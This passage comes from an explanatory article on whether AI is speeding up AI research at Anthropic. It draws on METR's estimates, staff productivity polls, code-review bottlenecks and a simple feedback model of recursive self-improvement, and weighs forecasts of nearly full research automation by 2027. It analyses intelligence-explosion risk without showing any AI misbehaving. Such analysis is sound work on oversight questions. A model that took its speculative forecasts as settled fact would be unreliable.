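| METR, including newer models that Anthropic had not released | about 1.9 times |

METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes these unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were at least three and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An acceleration that appears mainly in the last few months of data is hard to call sustained, but a real acceleration that began recently would look the same.

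Anthropic's private estimates were closer to METR's than its public ones were. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

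The difference between 1.7 and 2.1 matters mostly because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. The evidence can't settle the matter, because METR's range for the total runs from 1.3 to 3 and the share due to AI is a guess.

That share has also likely changed over time. Anthropic asked the people behind Claude Mythos Preview, a large step up from its predecessors, about their advances and reported that they had made them "without significant aid" from the AI models available at the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes that passage, suggests that more computing power probably helped as well. METR similarly thinks that other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Some of what looks like the start of a self-improvement cycle therefore probably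 came from people having good ideas.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees believe AI is helping them far more than this. In informal polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an increase in individual employees' speed isn't the same as an increase in the company's.

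Both figures could still be right. If about 55% of a company's work goes 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the company works twice as fast overall. But people also seem to be poor judges of their own speed. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only between 1.4 and 2. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February report on risks from automated research, objecting to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things.

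Anthropic says that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the average researcher's effective output. For example, if output were the square root of coding times everything else, 8 times as much code would mean about 2.8 times as much output.

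This requires each line of code to be as good and as concise as before. If an agent writes 300 lines to do what a person would have done in 100, the line count triples but the research is no further along. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### From writing code to reviewing it

Faster coding helps less if another step holds up the work. For example, a 2026 study by He and colleagues describes AI producing code faster than people can review it. In a March 2026 note, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A program can run those tests in minutes, but people still have to review the solutions that pass to find the acceptable ones.

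Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect on software more widely. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The formula for partial speed-ups gives roughly this gap between coding and releases if coding makes up a little over a third of the work in a release and AI doesn't speed up the rest.

Estimates for AI companies earlier in 2026 showed a similar pattern. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs other inputs.

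These results support Chollet's prediction about bottlenecks, but they don't show whether the limits on output will keep rising. Releases rose by thirty per cent, and a company that gets AI to do more of the reviewing might raise them again. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found many of the right faults, which gives some reason to think this is possible. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have reached the right verdicts.

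METR looked inside Anthropic for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and the computing power needed for training and experiments. It found no sign that any of these would prevent further progress within 12 months. This is evidence against an early halt, but METR isn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The public version also omits much of the analysis.

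### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the cycle may not sustain itself. A company could buy a tool that doubles its speed, then work at that speed for years without getting any faster. The cycle can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large.

A simplified model makes this clearer. Suppose that each gain leads, through faster research, to a further gain that is *r* times as large. A first gain of 100 points then leads to another 100 × *r* points, then 100 × *r*², and so on. The total depends enormously on how close *r* is to 1:

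| r | Total gain from the first 100 points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | no limit |

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In the simplified model, which isn't Naam's own, that would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. Self-improvement would then add only 11 to 25% to the progress people were already making.

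In their work on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also think that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but they find that it is getting stronger. A rise in *r* from 0.1 to 0.2 is hardly noticeable, whereas a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total. A loop that has had little effect so far could therefore start to matter quite suddenly. Kirgis and colleagues note that Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities from "broad" ones and consider what happens if progress speeds up only on the narrow ones. Kirgis and colleagues found something close to this in their own experiment.

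Naam wrote before METR's report came out. The report doesn't give a value for *r*, because it estimates how much faster research has become, not how much of that speed-up will feed into the next one. But it should reduce confidence that the feedback is very weak. METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

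Some people expect full automation of AI research soon. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that estimates of the speed-up keep rising, that METR found no clear bottleneck, and that the companies' statements about their own progress support the same conclusion. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates might be wrong or that a bottleneck might still appear.

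The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If Claude's share of research leadership rose from 1% to 26% in six months and keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches about 92% in February 2027. The share might also stop at 40% because the remaining work needs the judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. The forecasters aren't unreasonable, but two points are too few to show which of these paths the share will follow.

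### What a year of acceleration can't reveal

As Forethought warned, a short period of measurement can't show whether growth will ever end. Two systems could begin with almost exactly the same growth rate, one growing exponentially forever and the other following an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 times its starting ability. When the first had reached 4 times its starting ability, the second would have reached 3.99 times. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace could be off by half in either direction, so no measurement of this kind could detect such a small difference.

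The failures can't settle the question either. Kirgis and colleagues' agents may have lacked something that no amount of training will supply, or something that next year's models will have. The two rejected papers don't prove that there is a permanent limit, just as the ARC-AGI-3 scores didn't prove it in March 2026.

The record also contains no example of a system improving on its own. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. People chose most of the goals. The company supplied the data and kept adding computing power, although faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. If the pace of the company's research doubled again under the same conditions, we would still have no evidence about what a machine could do without those goals, data and computing power.
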